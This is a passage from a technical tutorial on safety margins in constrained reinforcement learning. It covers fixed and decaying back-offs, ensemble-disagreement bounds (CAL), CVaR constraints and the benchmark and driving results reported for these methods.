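Suppose the estimates are perfect, $K$ is 0.01 and the multiplier never exceeds 2. The first term on the right is then at most 200 units of cost. Without a margin, the total excess could stay at 200. With $b=5.5$, the total excess is at most zero after 37 updates, because $37\times5.5$ is just over 200. If the estimates have errors, the margin eventually offsets the excess only if $b$ is larger than the average error.

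Theorists usually track how regret and total violation grow with the number of episodes $T$. Regret is the reward the agent gives up relative to the best policy within the budget, summed over all episodes. When total violation grows as $\sqrt T$, a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ in every episode adds up to the same order and can cancel it. The reward lost to the margin also grows only as $\sqrt T$, so it doesn't change the order of the regret. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) recount in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs via Decaying Safety Margins* that Liu and colleagues (2021) and Kalagarla and colleagues (2025) used margins in this way to keep total violation bounded while regret grew as $\sqrt T$.

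These results bound the sum of violations over training, so a low-cost episode can offset a high-cost one. A training run that alternates between policies costing 35 and policies costing 5 averages 20, so it has no total violation against a budget of 25, even though half of its policies are 10 units over. The engineer deploys only one policy, usually the last, and a bound on the sum does little to limit that policy's cost.

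### A margin that shrinks during training

Zuo and colleagues add up only the violations and let nothing offset them, a measure called strong violation. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, uses a margin $\epsilon_t$ that shrinks over time. Written for costs, their bound on the violation in episode $t$ has the form

$$\big[J_C(\pi_t)-d\big]_+\;\le\;\big[a_t-\epsilon_t\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The term $a_t$ collects the errors from unfinished optimization, from limited data and from the extra terms that stabilize training. Once $\epsilon_t$ is at least as large as $a_t$, later episodes add nothing to the total. Their proof therefore works out how fast each part of $a_t$ shrinks and makes the margin shrink no faster. The slowest parts shrink as $t^{-1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors, and so does the margin. This is slow: leaving the logarithms aside, the margin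 halves by episode 64 and is still a tenth of its starting value at episode one million.

With this schedule, total strong violation stays bounded up to logarithmic factors, while regret grows as $T^{5/6}$, faster than the $\sqrt T$ of methods that allow violations to cancel. The offset also requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. The Slater gap $\Xi$ is the difference between the budget and that policy's cost. An agent that follows this policy in a share $b/\Xi$ of episodes and the best policy in the rest meets the limit $d-b$, so the offset lowers reward by at most that share of the reward difference between the two policies. If the strictly safe policy has a cost of 10, then $\Xi=15$, and an offset of 5.5 lowers reward by at most 37% of the difference.

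The bound on total violation is constant in $T$, but it can be very large because the main argument applies only once the margin is below half the Slater gap, and the proof assumes the worst possible violation in every earlier episode. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, and they multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$ because it was too conservative. FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while the two comparison methods oscillated. But the guarantee does not cover a margin scaled down this far, and the stabilizing terms seem to explain much of the result, since removing them brought back severe oscillation.

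### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

FlexDOME counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and uses the counts to compute optimistic estimates. For costs, these are deliberate underestimates, largest where data are scarce. The margin has to cover the underestimate, which is possible because a formula bounds the underestimate's size and it shrinks as the counts grow. A robot with continuous sensors almost never visits the same state twice, so it has no such counts. Nobody has a comparable formula for the cost critic's error, which more training does not reliably reduce.

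Other assumptions fail as well. FlexDOME updates the action probabilities separately in every state, whereas a network shares its weights across states. An update that makes one corridor safer can therefore make another more dangerous. The proof also relies on the fact that a constrained problem over all possible policies has no gap between its original and Lagrangian forms. A network can represent only some of these policies, and gradient training may stop at a local optimum among them. Finally, the algorithm uses $\Xi$ to cap the multiplier, and an engineer who hasn't measured $J_{\min}$ won't know a safe value for $\Xi$.

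For neural networks, the decay of the margin is the hardest part of the theory to justify. If the critic ends up underestimating cost by 3 units while the margin shrinks to 1, an algorithm that compares the critic's estimate with the limit ends 2 units over budget. A constant offset of 5.5 units would have covered the error. An engineer should reduce the margin only if new measurements show a smaller excess.

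### Errors that add up over an episode

A margin for the whole episode also limits how wrong the cost prediction may be at each step. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out this condition for a method that learns from a fixed dataset. If the expected absolute error per step is at most $\sigma$, an episode lasts $H$ steps and the planned cost lies $b$ below the budget, then

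$$J_C\le d-b+\sigma H,$$

so the margin has to exceed $\sigma H$. (Their printed assumption leaves a gap of only half the margin that appears in their theorem, so it is safest to read $b$ as the actual gap between planned cost and budget.) For the robot's 1,000-step episodes, an offset of 5.5 tolerates an error of 0.0055 per step, about a fifth of the 0.025 that the budget allows per step on average. The condition is strict because it treats every error as an underestimate. Independent errors would mostly cancel over 1,000 steps, but the selection effect pushes errors in the same direction.

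Su and colleagues also bound the probability that a single episode stays within the budget. If no step costs more than $C_{\max}$, it is at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{(b-\sigma H)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\right).$$

For the robot, $C_{\max}$ is 1. Even with perfect predictions, an offset of 5.5 guarantees only a 1.5% probability of staying within the budget. Guaranteeing 95% would take an offset of 77, which is three times the budget. The formula is therefore not useful for choosing an offset for long episodes.

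One method has a back-off built into its training data. It trains a network to imitate recorded actions, given the remaining budget. Before training, it discards every episode that went over budget and relabels the rest as if each had started with the full budget. With a budget of 25, an episode that cost 15 is labelled with a remaining budget that starts at 25 and ends at 10. When the engineer later requests a budget of 25, the network imitates behaviour that cost anywhere from 0 to 25. In its developers' tests, the method met the cost limit on 35 of 38 tasks. But the engineer cannot set the size of the back-off directly, because it depends on which episodes are in the dataset.

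### Raising the budget during training

A schedule can also start with a strict limit and relax it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues do this in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) to reduce violations during training. They had observed that strict budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training, and they suggest that the agent quickly learns to avoid the most dangerous actions. Their method, Simmer, gives the policy its remaining budget as an extra input. For example, a robot that has used 20 of its budget of 25 receives the number 5 and can act more carefully. The extra input also lets the same network train under a series of different starting budgets.

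The simplest version follows a fixed list of rising budgets, which cannot adjust when costs jump. Sootla and colleagues instead use the measured cost to adjust the budget after every round of training, in one of two ways. The first is a controller that responds to the current gap between a reference budget and the measured cost, and to the sum of recent gaps. If the sum is ignored, the gain is 0.5 and the reference budget is 15, a measured cost of 12 raises the budget by 1.5, and a measured cost of 21 lowers it by 3 unless a cap on the step size makes the change smaller. The second method learns by trial and error whether to move one step up the list, stay or move one step down. Its reward is highest for moving down when cost is well over the budget and for moving up when cost is well under it.

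Both versions assume the agent can solve the task at every budget on the list, so the lower bound on the training limit also applies to the starting value. On Button, a schedule that started at 20 would have begun at a limit where PPO-Lag kept less than a third of its return. In the experiments, scheduling improved safety during training, both for limits on average cost and for limits that every episode must meet.

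A schedule that ends at the true budget leaves the final policy with no back-off, however strict the early rounds were. An engineer who wants both strict early rounds and a final back-off can end the schedule at 19.5 instead of the true budget of 25. The pilot runs then have to use a similar schedule that ends at 25, because a different schedule could change the excess.

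## Scaling the margin by disagreement among cost critics

A fixed offset subtracts the same amount whether the critic was trained on thousands of examples of a situation or none. Training several critics helps distinguish these cases, because networks with different initial weights usually make similar predictions where they have plenty of data and different ones where they have little. Wu and colleagues set the margin according to how much the predictions differ.

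### The bound and the back-off it implies

The method replaces the single cost critic with an ensemble:

1. Create $E$ cost critics with the same architecture and different initial weights.
2. Train all of them on the same stored experience. Each critic builds its training targets from its own predictions.
3. For a given state and action, compute the mean $\bar Q$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ of the $E$ predictions.
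4. Add $k$ standard deviations to the mean, and use the result wherever the algorithm would have used one critic's prediction.

The result is an upper confidence bound on cost:

$$\hat Q^{+}(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)+k\,\sigma_Q(s,a),\qquad \sigma_Q=\sqrt{\tfrac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(\hat Q_i-\bar Q\big)^2}.$$

Suppose five critics predict costs of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, converted to episode units. The mean is 22 and the squared deviations add up to 40, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{40/5}=2.83$. The bound is the mean plus $k$ standard deviations. Against a budget of 25, the action passes at $k=0.5$, where the bound is 23.4, and fails at $k=2$, where it is 27.7. The bound reaches the budget at about $k=1.06$, and the action fails for any larger $k$.

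In training, the algorithm doesn't pass or fail single actions. It averages the bound over a batch and compares the average with the budget, and the condition then rearranges into a back-off:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q+k\sigma_Q\big]\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q\big]\le d-k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_Q\big].$$

The margin $b$ equals $k$ times the average disagreement among the cost critics. If the disagreement averages 2.83, then $k=0.5$ gives a margin of 1.4 and $k=2$ gives 5.7. If the disagreement later falls to 1, the same values of $k$ give margins of 0.5 and 2. The margin shrinks as the critics converge, without the preset schedule that FlexDOME needs.

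The multiplier update averages the critics' disagreement over actions stored in the replay buffer. The critics trained on those actions, so they probably agree more closely there than on the actions the current policy would take. If disagreement averages 1 on the stored actions and 3 on the current policy's, then with $k=0.5$ the update subtracts 0.5 from the budget, whereas using the current policy's actions would subtract 1.5.

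### How the bound changes the policy gradient

Unlike a fixed offset, which only moves the limit, the ensemble bound can change how actions rank by estimated cost. The action above has a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 2.83. Suppose the critics predict 22.5, 23, 23, 23 and 23.5 for a second action, which gives a higher mean of 23 but a standard deviation of only 0.32. With a single average critic and any fixed offset, the first action has the lower estimated cost by one unit. With the ensemble bound, the second action has the lower estimated cost once $k$ exceeds 0.4. At $k=2$, the bounds are 27.7 for the first action and 23.6 for the second.

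The disagreement term counters the selection effect by raising the estimated cost of actions where the critics' estimates are least certain, which is where large underestimates are most likely.

Differentiating the bound shows how it combines the critics. Write $z_i=(\hat Q_i-\bar Q)/\sigma_Q$ for the number of standard deviations by which critic $i$ lies above the mean. Then

$$\nabla_a\hat Q^{+}=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(1+k z_i\big)\,\nabla_a\hat Q_i.$$

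Critics with higher predictions get more weight. At $k=0.5$, the critic that predicts 26 gets a weight of 1.71 and the one that predicts 18 gets 0.29. At $k=2$, the lowest critic's weight is −1.83. If its prediction then rises from 18 to 19, the bound falls from 27.7 to 27.3, because the disagreement shrinks by more than the mean grows. A large $k$ can therefore push the policy toward actions for which the lowest critic predicts a higher cost. With six critics and $k=0.5$, a weight turns negative only if one critic accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

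An agent that avoids actions on which the critics disagree collects little data about them, so it may never learn that some of them have low cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that also trains critics from different initial weights on the same experience, but builds a *lower* bound on cost and uses it to guide exploration. This steers the agent toward uncertain actions, where new data can correct the estimates, but the agent risks incurring more cost while it explores.

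### Conservative Augmented Lagrangian

The upper bound alone gives an unsteady margin. Wu and colleagues point out that tuning $k$ cannot precisely control the margin's size, because the critics' disagreement fluctuates during training. They therefore add a second component that steadies the policy, and call the combination Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL). CAL runs on top of soft actor-critic.

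An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the usual linear one. Let $\hat J^{+}$ be the average of the upper bound over the batch and $w$ a positive weight. The policy maximizes

$$J_R-\lambda\big(\hat J^{+}-d\big)-\frac w2\big(\hat J^{+}-d\big)^2$$

as long as $\lambda/w>d-\hat J^{+}$. When the bound lies further below the budget than that, the policy maximizes reward alone. The gradient is the ordinary Lagrangian one with $\lambda$ replaced by

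$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+w(\hat J^{+}-d)\big).$$

With the robot's budget of 2.5 in critic units, $\lambda=1$ and $w=10$ (the value used for most of the benchmark tasks), the effective multiplier jumps to 3 if the bound averages 2.7. It drops to 0.5 if the bound averages 2.45, and is zero if the average is below 2.4. The ordinary multiplier would need many updates to move that far. The extra term acts like the proportional term in the PID method of Stooke and colleagues.

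The argument is that this reduces disagreement because the quadratic penalty damps the oscillation, which keeps the policy close to one local optimum. New experience then concentrates around the states and actions that this policy visits. As the critics train on more data from that region, their predictions converge and the back-off shrinks, so the policy can use more of the budget.

Wu and colleagues prove only the first step. They define an energy that combines the speeds at which the policy and the multiplier change, and show that it decreases near a local optimum if $w$ is large enough. The proof treats training as continuous in time. The remaining steps are plausible, but they establish only that the critics agree, and critics can agree on an estimate that is too low.

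The evidence on the bound's accuracy comes from Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to keep its speed down, and PointButton2, a version of the Button task. In both, the standard deviation decayed toward zero while the bound moved toward the measured discounted cost. On Hopper the bound began above the true cost, as intended. On PointButton2 it did not overestimate cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to sparse costs that make the values hard to learn. The margin was thus least dependable when the critics had seen few costs.

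### What the ablations show

Wu and colleagues varied $k$ from 0 to 2 on Hopper, PointButton2 and CarButton1, with the quadratic penalty in place. Larger values generally lowered cost in training and test episodes, but values that were too large limited reward. At $k=0$, which leaves the plain average of the critics, violations rose considerably, and the policy still had not met the constraint by the end of training on PointButton2 and CarButton1. This is the most direct evidence that the disagreement term helps, since averaging several critics and damping the multiplier weren't enough to meet the constraint on those two tasks.

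On Hopper and PointButton2, the full method at $k=0.5$ had far fewer violations and smaller swings in training cost than the upper bound without the quadratic penalty, run at $k$ between 0.5 and 2. An engineer whose training cost oscillates should therefore damp the multiplier before raising $k$.

With the weight $w$ at zero, severe oscillation hurt both reward and constraint satisfaction. Raising it to as much as 1,000 reduced the oscillation but slowed the growth in reward, because a heavy penalty on crossing the conservative limit also makes that limit relax more slowly. Wu and colleagues used 10 on most tasks, 100 on one and 1,000 on two others.

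The number of critics mattered less. More critics generally meant lower cost, with a clearer benefit on the harder CarButton2 than on Hopper or PointButton2. Part of this effect may come from a larger margin, because the standard deviation of a small sample tends to underestimate the true spread. For independent normal predictions with true spread $\sigma$, it averages $0.80\sigma$ with four critics and $0.90\sigma$ with eight. Going from four critics to eight at a fixed $k$ would then widen the back-off by about 13%, so a fair test of ensemble size would adjust $k$ to compensate.

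In the wider comparison, CAL beat three other off-policy methods when data were limited, and it reached rewards similar to those of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples. On most tasks it updated its networks 20 times per environment step, more than the default for the other off-policy methods. To check whether this explained the difference, Wu and colleagues raised the update rate of those methods on two tasks. The methods then earned higher rewards but did not satisfy the constraints any better.

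### The advertising deployment

The method also ran for four weeks on a live advertising platform. Each advertiser sets a target return on its spending, and the bidding policy maximizes total payments while meeting those targets. Each action multiplies the bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The policy could change only once a week, so each week's 51.2 million bids came from a fixed policy. The test rotated 47,244 advertisers among the competing methods' policies so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison.

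The table gives the share of violated return targets. Besides CAL and Worst-Case SAC, it includes soft actor-critic with a PID multiplier (SAC-PIDLag) and two other constrained algorithms, CVPO and CUP.

| Week | Worst-Case SAC | CVPO | CUP | SAC-PIDLag | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.43% | 31.66% | 31.86% | 32.30% | 30.55% |
| 2 | 25.51% | 23.44% | 22.63% | 25.77% | 23.04% |
| 3 | 22.57% | 21.38% | 20.88% | 23.12% | 18.15% |
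| 4 | 22.70% | 20.52% | 19.50% | 23.07% | 17.26% |

CAL had the lowest violation rate in weeks 3 and 4 and was a close second in weeks 1 and 2. It also brought in the highest payments every week, so its low violation rate did not come with lower revenue. The size of the payment advantage is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues normalized the payments for confidentiality. One entry is exactly zero, which suggests that they subtracted the smallest value. If so, ratios between methods would mean little.

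A rate of 17% is still about one target in six, but the upper bound limits only the average cost. The deployment compared whole algorithms and didn't include a version at $k=0$, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the disagreement term.

### Taking the maximum of the critics

A simpler rule takes the highest prediction and needs no $k$. In the example the maximum is 26, equivalent to $k=1.41$ for these five predictions, so the action fails against a budget of 25. With four critics and normal predictions, the maximum corresponds on average to a $k$ of about 1.3. But the average maximum grows as critics are added, from $1.03\sigma$ above the true mean with four to $1.42\sigma$ with eight, so the ensemble size controls how conservative the rule is. The maximum does avoid the negative weights, though, because raising one prediction can never lower it.

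*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum of four critics' predictions in a shield, a filter that changes a trained policy's actions during deployment. At each step, the shield takes a set of candidate actions, eight in the tasks with continuous controls, and compares the maximum predicted cost of each with the remaining budget. It multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the predicted overspend. With a remaining budget of 25, an action with a maximum predicted cost of 26 keeps 37% of its weight, but it would keep its full weight if the shield used the critics' mean prediction of 22.

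They also tested whether the maximum behaves like an upper bound. A valid bound on future cost should cover the cost of the current step plus the predicted cost from the next state onward. They measured how often the predictions passed a discounted version of this check:

| Task | Mean of the critics | Maximum of the critics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point | 93.2% | 89.8% |
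| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% |

The maximum did better on three tasks and worse on two. It can do worse because it raises the prediction for the next state as well as the current one, which widens the gap when the critics disagree more about the next state. The check also tests only whether the predictions are consistent with one another, so a set of critics could pass it at most steps and still underestimate the cost of whole episodes.

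Adding the shield to the policy reduced average cost on Ant from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised return by 31%. On HalfCheetah, it reduced cost by 81% but also reduced return by 39%. These figures do not isolate the effect of using the maximum, because Kwon and colleagues did not compare the shield with one that uses the mean.

### Upper bounds with a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the agent cannot collect the new data that shrinks the margin in CAL. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with four critics and a larger $k$ of 2. It also adds a term to the critics' training that raises the predicted cost of the policy's own actions.

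Their algorithm uses the bound to choose what to optimize. At the start of training, it maximizes reward alone if the bound is below 80% of the limit and reduces cost alone if the bound exceeds 120%. In between, it combines the two gradients, and if they conflict, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other. Both thresholds move to 100% as training goes on. As written, the algorithm takes the cost gradient from the cost critic without the disagreement term. The ensemble therefore acts as a variable back-off but doesn't steer the policy away from uncertain actions. A separate penalty does that by keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, which a diffusion model has learned to imitate.

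On four velocity tasks with a cost limit of 10, the method's costs were 0.89, 0, 0.79 and 0.30 times the limit, while each of the six comparison methods exceeded the limit on at least one task. Guo and colleagues varied the cost limit and the strength of the imitation penalty but not $k$, so it is unknown how much the bound contributed.

### Choosing k

Researchers choose $k$ by trial, because no single value works for every task, even with one method on standard benchmarks. Wu and colleagues report using 0.5 for every benchmark task except PointPush1, where they used 0.8. In the instructions for their published code, *CAL*, they set $k=0$ for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, and move the conservatism into the training of the critics, which they found more effective there.

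An engineer can estimate a starting value for $k$ from the error measurements described earlier. Suppose the total error is 0.7 critic units and the disagreement on the same batch averages 0.28. Covering the error then requires $k=0.7/0.28=2.5$, and the benchmark setting of 0.5 would cover only a fifth of it. The ratio needs rechecking after retraining, because disagreement can fall faster than error. If disagreement drops to 0.1 while the error stays at 0.7, the required $k$ rises to 7. Adding a small fixed offset to the disagreement term keeps the margin from shrinking to zero.

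Under ideal conditions, $k$ could be read as a confidence level. If the critics' errors at an action were independent, normal and centred on zero, the bound would cover the true cost with the probability that a $t$ distribution with $E-1$ degrees of freedom assigns to values below $k\sqrt{E-1}$. For six critics, that probability is 84% at $k=0.5$ and 99.7% at $k=2$.

Cost critics do not meet these conditions. They all train on the same data and differ only in their initial weights, whereas a statistical bootstrap would give each critic a different resample of the data. Their disagreement therefore reflects the effect of initialization and leaves out any error they share. Unmodified critics also tend to underestimate cost, as Gao and colleagues measured, so their errors are not centred on zero.

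The calculation fails when the agent chooses actions by their bounds, even if everything else holds. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost and independent errors, and the agent takes the one with the lowest bound. That bound covers the true cost only if all ten bounds do, so the probability falls from 84% to $0.84^{10}$, or about 18%. At $k=2$ it falls from about 98% to 79%. Correlated errors would reduce the drop by an unknown amount.

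Methods with an explicit probability guarantee rely on more structure. *Safety by Design* (2026) deals with contextual bandits, where the agent observes a situation and chooses an action that has only immediate consequences. Reward and cost follow models of known form with unknown parameters. The method builds a region around each parameter estimate so that both regions contain the true parameters with probability at least $1-2\delta'$, where the designer chooses $\delta'$.

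*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) comes closer to the robot's problem. It adds an allowance to a cost estimate computed from a batch of experience, and a concentration inequality guarantees that the allowance covers the sampling error with probability at least $1-\delta$. To guarantee that the constraint is satisfied, the paper also assumes that the true cost exceeds the estimate's expected value by at most a known amount $\varepsilon$. The engineer has to justify $\varepsilon$ separately, because the probability $1-\delta$ applies only to the sampling error.

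## Scaling the margin by the spread of costs or by past violations

Critics trained on plenty of data may give nearly identical estimates, which reduces the disagreement margin to nearly zero. The cost of an episode can still vary widely by chance. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests agents in a small maze where this happens. The short path to the goal costs 2 units if a guard is absent and 20 if one is present, and the agent can't see which. A longer path always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has an expected cost of $0.85\times2+0.15\times20=4.7$, just under the limit of 5.

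Well-trained critics would all predict a cost of about 4.7 for the short path, but the standard deviation of the actual cost would stay at 6.4 however much data they were trained on, because the guard appears in 15% of episodes. A margin meant to keep single episodes within the budget has to depend on this spread.

### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes stays at or below, then

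$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

An engineer can estimate CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ from 100 test episodes by averaging the ten highest episode costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its expected cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR is 100.

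A CVaR within the budget also caps the violation rate. If the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of at most 25, the lowest cost among them is at most 25, so the other 90% of episodes are also within the budget. A low violation rate doesn't guarantee a low CVaR, however, since a policy with a cost of 200 in 5% of its episodes and zero in the rest has a violation rate of only 5%, but its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is again 100.

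### The margin in worst-case soft actor-critic

Worst-case soft actor-critic (Worst-Case SAC) puts CVaR in place of expected cost in the constraint. As *GIN* (2022) describes it, the algorithm learns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$ for the future cost of each action and treats that cost as normally distributed. CVaR then has a closed form:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+k_\alpha s,\qquad k_\alpha=\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha},$$

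where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Requiring $\text{CVaR}_\alpha\le d$ is the same as requiring $\mu\le d-k_\alpha s$, so the back-off is $b=k_\alpha s$. The factor is 0.80 for the worst half of outcomes, 1.75 for the worst tenth and 2.06 for the worst twentieth.

Suppose the robot's episode costs have a standard deviation of 8. At $\alpha=0.1$ the margin is $1.75\times8=14.0$, and the expected cost may not exceed 11.0. At $\alpha=0.5$ the margin is 6.4 and the limit on expected cost is 18.6. With a standard deviation of 15, the margin at $\alpha=0.1$ would be 26.3, more than the whole budget. Some policy may still satisfy the constraint, because the spread usually shrinks along with the mean. If the standard deviation stays at 60% of the mean, a policy with an expected cost of 12.2 satisfies the constraint.

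The normal distribution is a poor match for costs that are usually zero and occasionally large. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) makes the same approximation because the closed form is quick to compute at every update, but notes that a normal distribution has one peak and light tails. The formula can be too low or too high, so an engineer can't assume that it errs on the safe side. For the policy that spends 100 units in a tenth of its episodes, it gives 63 when the true value is 100. If only one episode in a hundred costs 100, it gives 18.5 when the true value is 10.

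Later versions predict a set of quantiles of the cost and average the highest ones, so the cost distribution can have any shape. But the tail is harder to learn than the mean. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that the error in CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt\alpha$, where $\delta$ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. With $\delta=2$, the estimate can be off by up to 6.3 units for the worst tenth ($\alpha=0.1$) and 8.9 for the worst twentieth ($\alpha=0.05$). They therefore update the multiplier from the CVaR of recently measured episode costs and use the critic's estimate only to train the policy.

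Tetteh and Fleming also point out that the critic's tail describes the cost that follows a given state and action, whereas the budget applies to whole episodes. Suppose half of all floors always cost the robot 40 units, the other half cost nothing, and its sensors show which kind it is on. The critic then predicts no spread in cost on either kind of floor. Averaged over floors, its CVaR is 20, which is within the budget, although half of the episodes cost 40.

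Discounting can also cause the opposite error. Li and colleagues convert the episode limit to critic units with the formula for evenly spread cost, which is correct for the mean. But if costs at different steps are independent, discounting divides the mean by 10 and the standard deviation by only 4.5. For example, a robot that touches a hazard on 1.6% of its steps, with each step independent, has an expected cost of 16, a standard deviation of 4 and a CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ of 23, which is within the budget of 25. In critic units the CVaR is about 3.2 and the limit is 2.5, so the algorithm would reject a policy that meets the requirement.

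### How large the margin becomes in practice

*Optimistic Exploration* also introduces optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), which keeps Worst-Case SAC's constraint and adds the optimistic exploration from the previous section. The table compares the two with SAC-Lag, which limits only expected cost. The limit was 10, and each method had ten training runs. "Tail" means the CVaR at the level that the method constrained.

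| Method | Goal: return | Goal: mean cost | Goal: tail | Button: return | Button: mean cost | Button: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 35.1 | 15.5 | – | 14.6 | 19.7 | – |
| Worst-Case SAC, worst half | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, worst half | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Worst-Case SAC, worst quarter | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, worst quarter | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

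With the limit on the worst half, ORAC's mean cost ended about 5 units below the budget of 10, so the margin for spread took up roughly half the budget. On Goal, this reduced return very little. On Button, limiting the worst quarter reduced return by 23% relative to SAC-Lag, and the tail cost still exceeded 10. SAC-Lag is a weak comparison because it exceeded its limit by more than half, and the experiment didn't include a SAC-Lag agent trained against a lower limit.

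In the maze, the tail constraint sometimes stopped the agent from doing the task at all. An agent whose cost limit applies to the worst 5% of outcomes should take the long path. Worst-Case SAC learned to take it in 60% of runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in 30% when the chance was 10%. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path, which the paper attributes to cautious exploration and an overestimate of the long path's cost. ORAC found the long path in 100% of runs with a 15% chance of a guard and in 80% with a 10% chance.

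Tetteh and Fleming tested lower limits. On the two locomotion tasks with the worst tails under standard training, Lagrangian agents trained with a reduced limit brought the worst tenth of episodes within a budget of 25 without losing return. The comparison used only one seed per setting, but it suggests that a fixed offset can control the tail on tasks where safe behaviour also earns high reward. A variant of ORAC without a tail term also did this, on all three seeds of both tasks.

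None of the methods tested worked on navigation tasks with many hazards. Experiments on the Goal task tightened the constraint in four ways, including a CVaR critic and a multiplier driven by the worst recent episodes. As the penalty grew, return fell to zero while the worst tenth of episodes still averaged more than about 130 units of cost. Constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139 in these experiments, so a tenth of the episodes produced 73% of the cost. One proposed explanation is that the hazards lie where the robot has to go.

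These results seem to contradict ORAC's success on the same task. Both budgets allow 0.025 units per step, so the limits were equally strict on average. But ORAC trained for five million steps instead of one million, with shorter episodes and a modified simulator. It also had to control the worst half or quarter of episodes rather than the worst tenth. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

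### Removing the lowest cost quantiles

Li and colleagues' method, constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning (COX-Q), can build a margin by discarding the lowest cost predictions. Each of five cost critics predicts a set of quantiles. The algorithm pools and sorts these quantiles, removes a chosen number from the bottom, and averages the rest. For rewards, it removes quantiles from the top.

Suppose two critics predict cost quantiles of 0, 2, 6, 20 and 0, 4, 8, 24. The pooled mean is 8. Removing the two zeros raises it to 10.7, a margin of 2.7. If all eight predictions were equal, removal would change nothing, so the margin grows with the spread of the pool, whether that comes from chance or from disagreement between the critics. Because the critics train on the shortened list, bootstrapping passes the increase back from step to step, as it does with an underestimate, and a small removal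 can raise the final estimate a lot. On velocity tasks, where Li and colleagues removed five cost quantiles, test costs fell to nearly zero, well below the limit.

They turned off quantile removal for navigation because costs and goal rewards are rare there, and removing too many quantiles can stall learning. This may be because removal distorts estimates of rare events. If nine of ten pooled cost quantiles are 0 and the tenth is 10, dropping five zeros doubles the estimated cost from 1 to 2. If the top quantile holds all of a rare goal reward, dropping it reduces the estimated reward to 0. For navigation, they kept the pooled critics but computed the margin from the CVaR of the worst half, as in Worst-Case SAC.

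### The driving tests

Li and colleagues also trained agents to overtake on a highway, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction among simulated traffic. Colliding or leaving the road incurs a cost of 10 units, and an episode times out if the car doesn't reach its goal within 60 seconds. The table gives collisions in the 2,000 test episodes per scenario, with timeouts in brackets.

| Scenario | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
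|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 (2) | 186 (1) | 97 (887) | 99 (0) |
| Intersection | 33 (0) | 23 (1) | 18 (12) | 12 (0) |
| T-junction | 55 (0) | 36 (17) | 28 (86) | 21 (5) |

In overtaking, ORAC had 97 collisions and COX-Q had 99, but 44% of ORAC's episodes timed out before the car reached its goal, a sign of excessive caution. Among the episodes that didn't time out, ORAC collided in 8.7% and COX-Q in 5.0%. Cost alone doesn't show this difference, because a timeout adds nothing to it.

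The comparison is little help in judging margins, because Li and colleagues removed no cost quantiles in the driving tasks. They also rebuilt ORAC on COX-Q's critics, so the two agents differ in how they explore. ORAC explores along a weighted sum of reward and cost gradients. When cost is above the limit, COX-Q adjusts the exploration direction so that estimated reward doesn't fall and estimated cost doesn't rise. During training, ORAC had 3,215 collisions and road departures in overtaking, nearly twice COX-Q's 1,665, yet it learned to drive more timidly than COX-Q.

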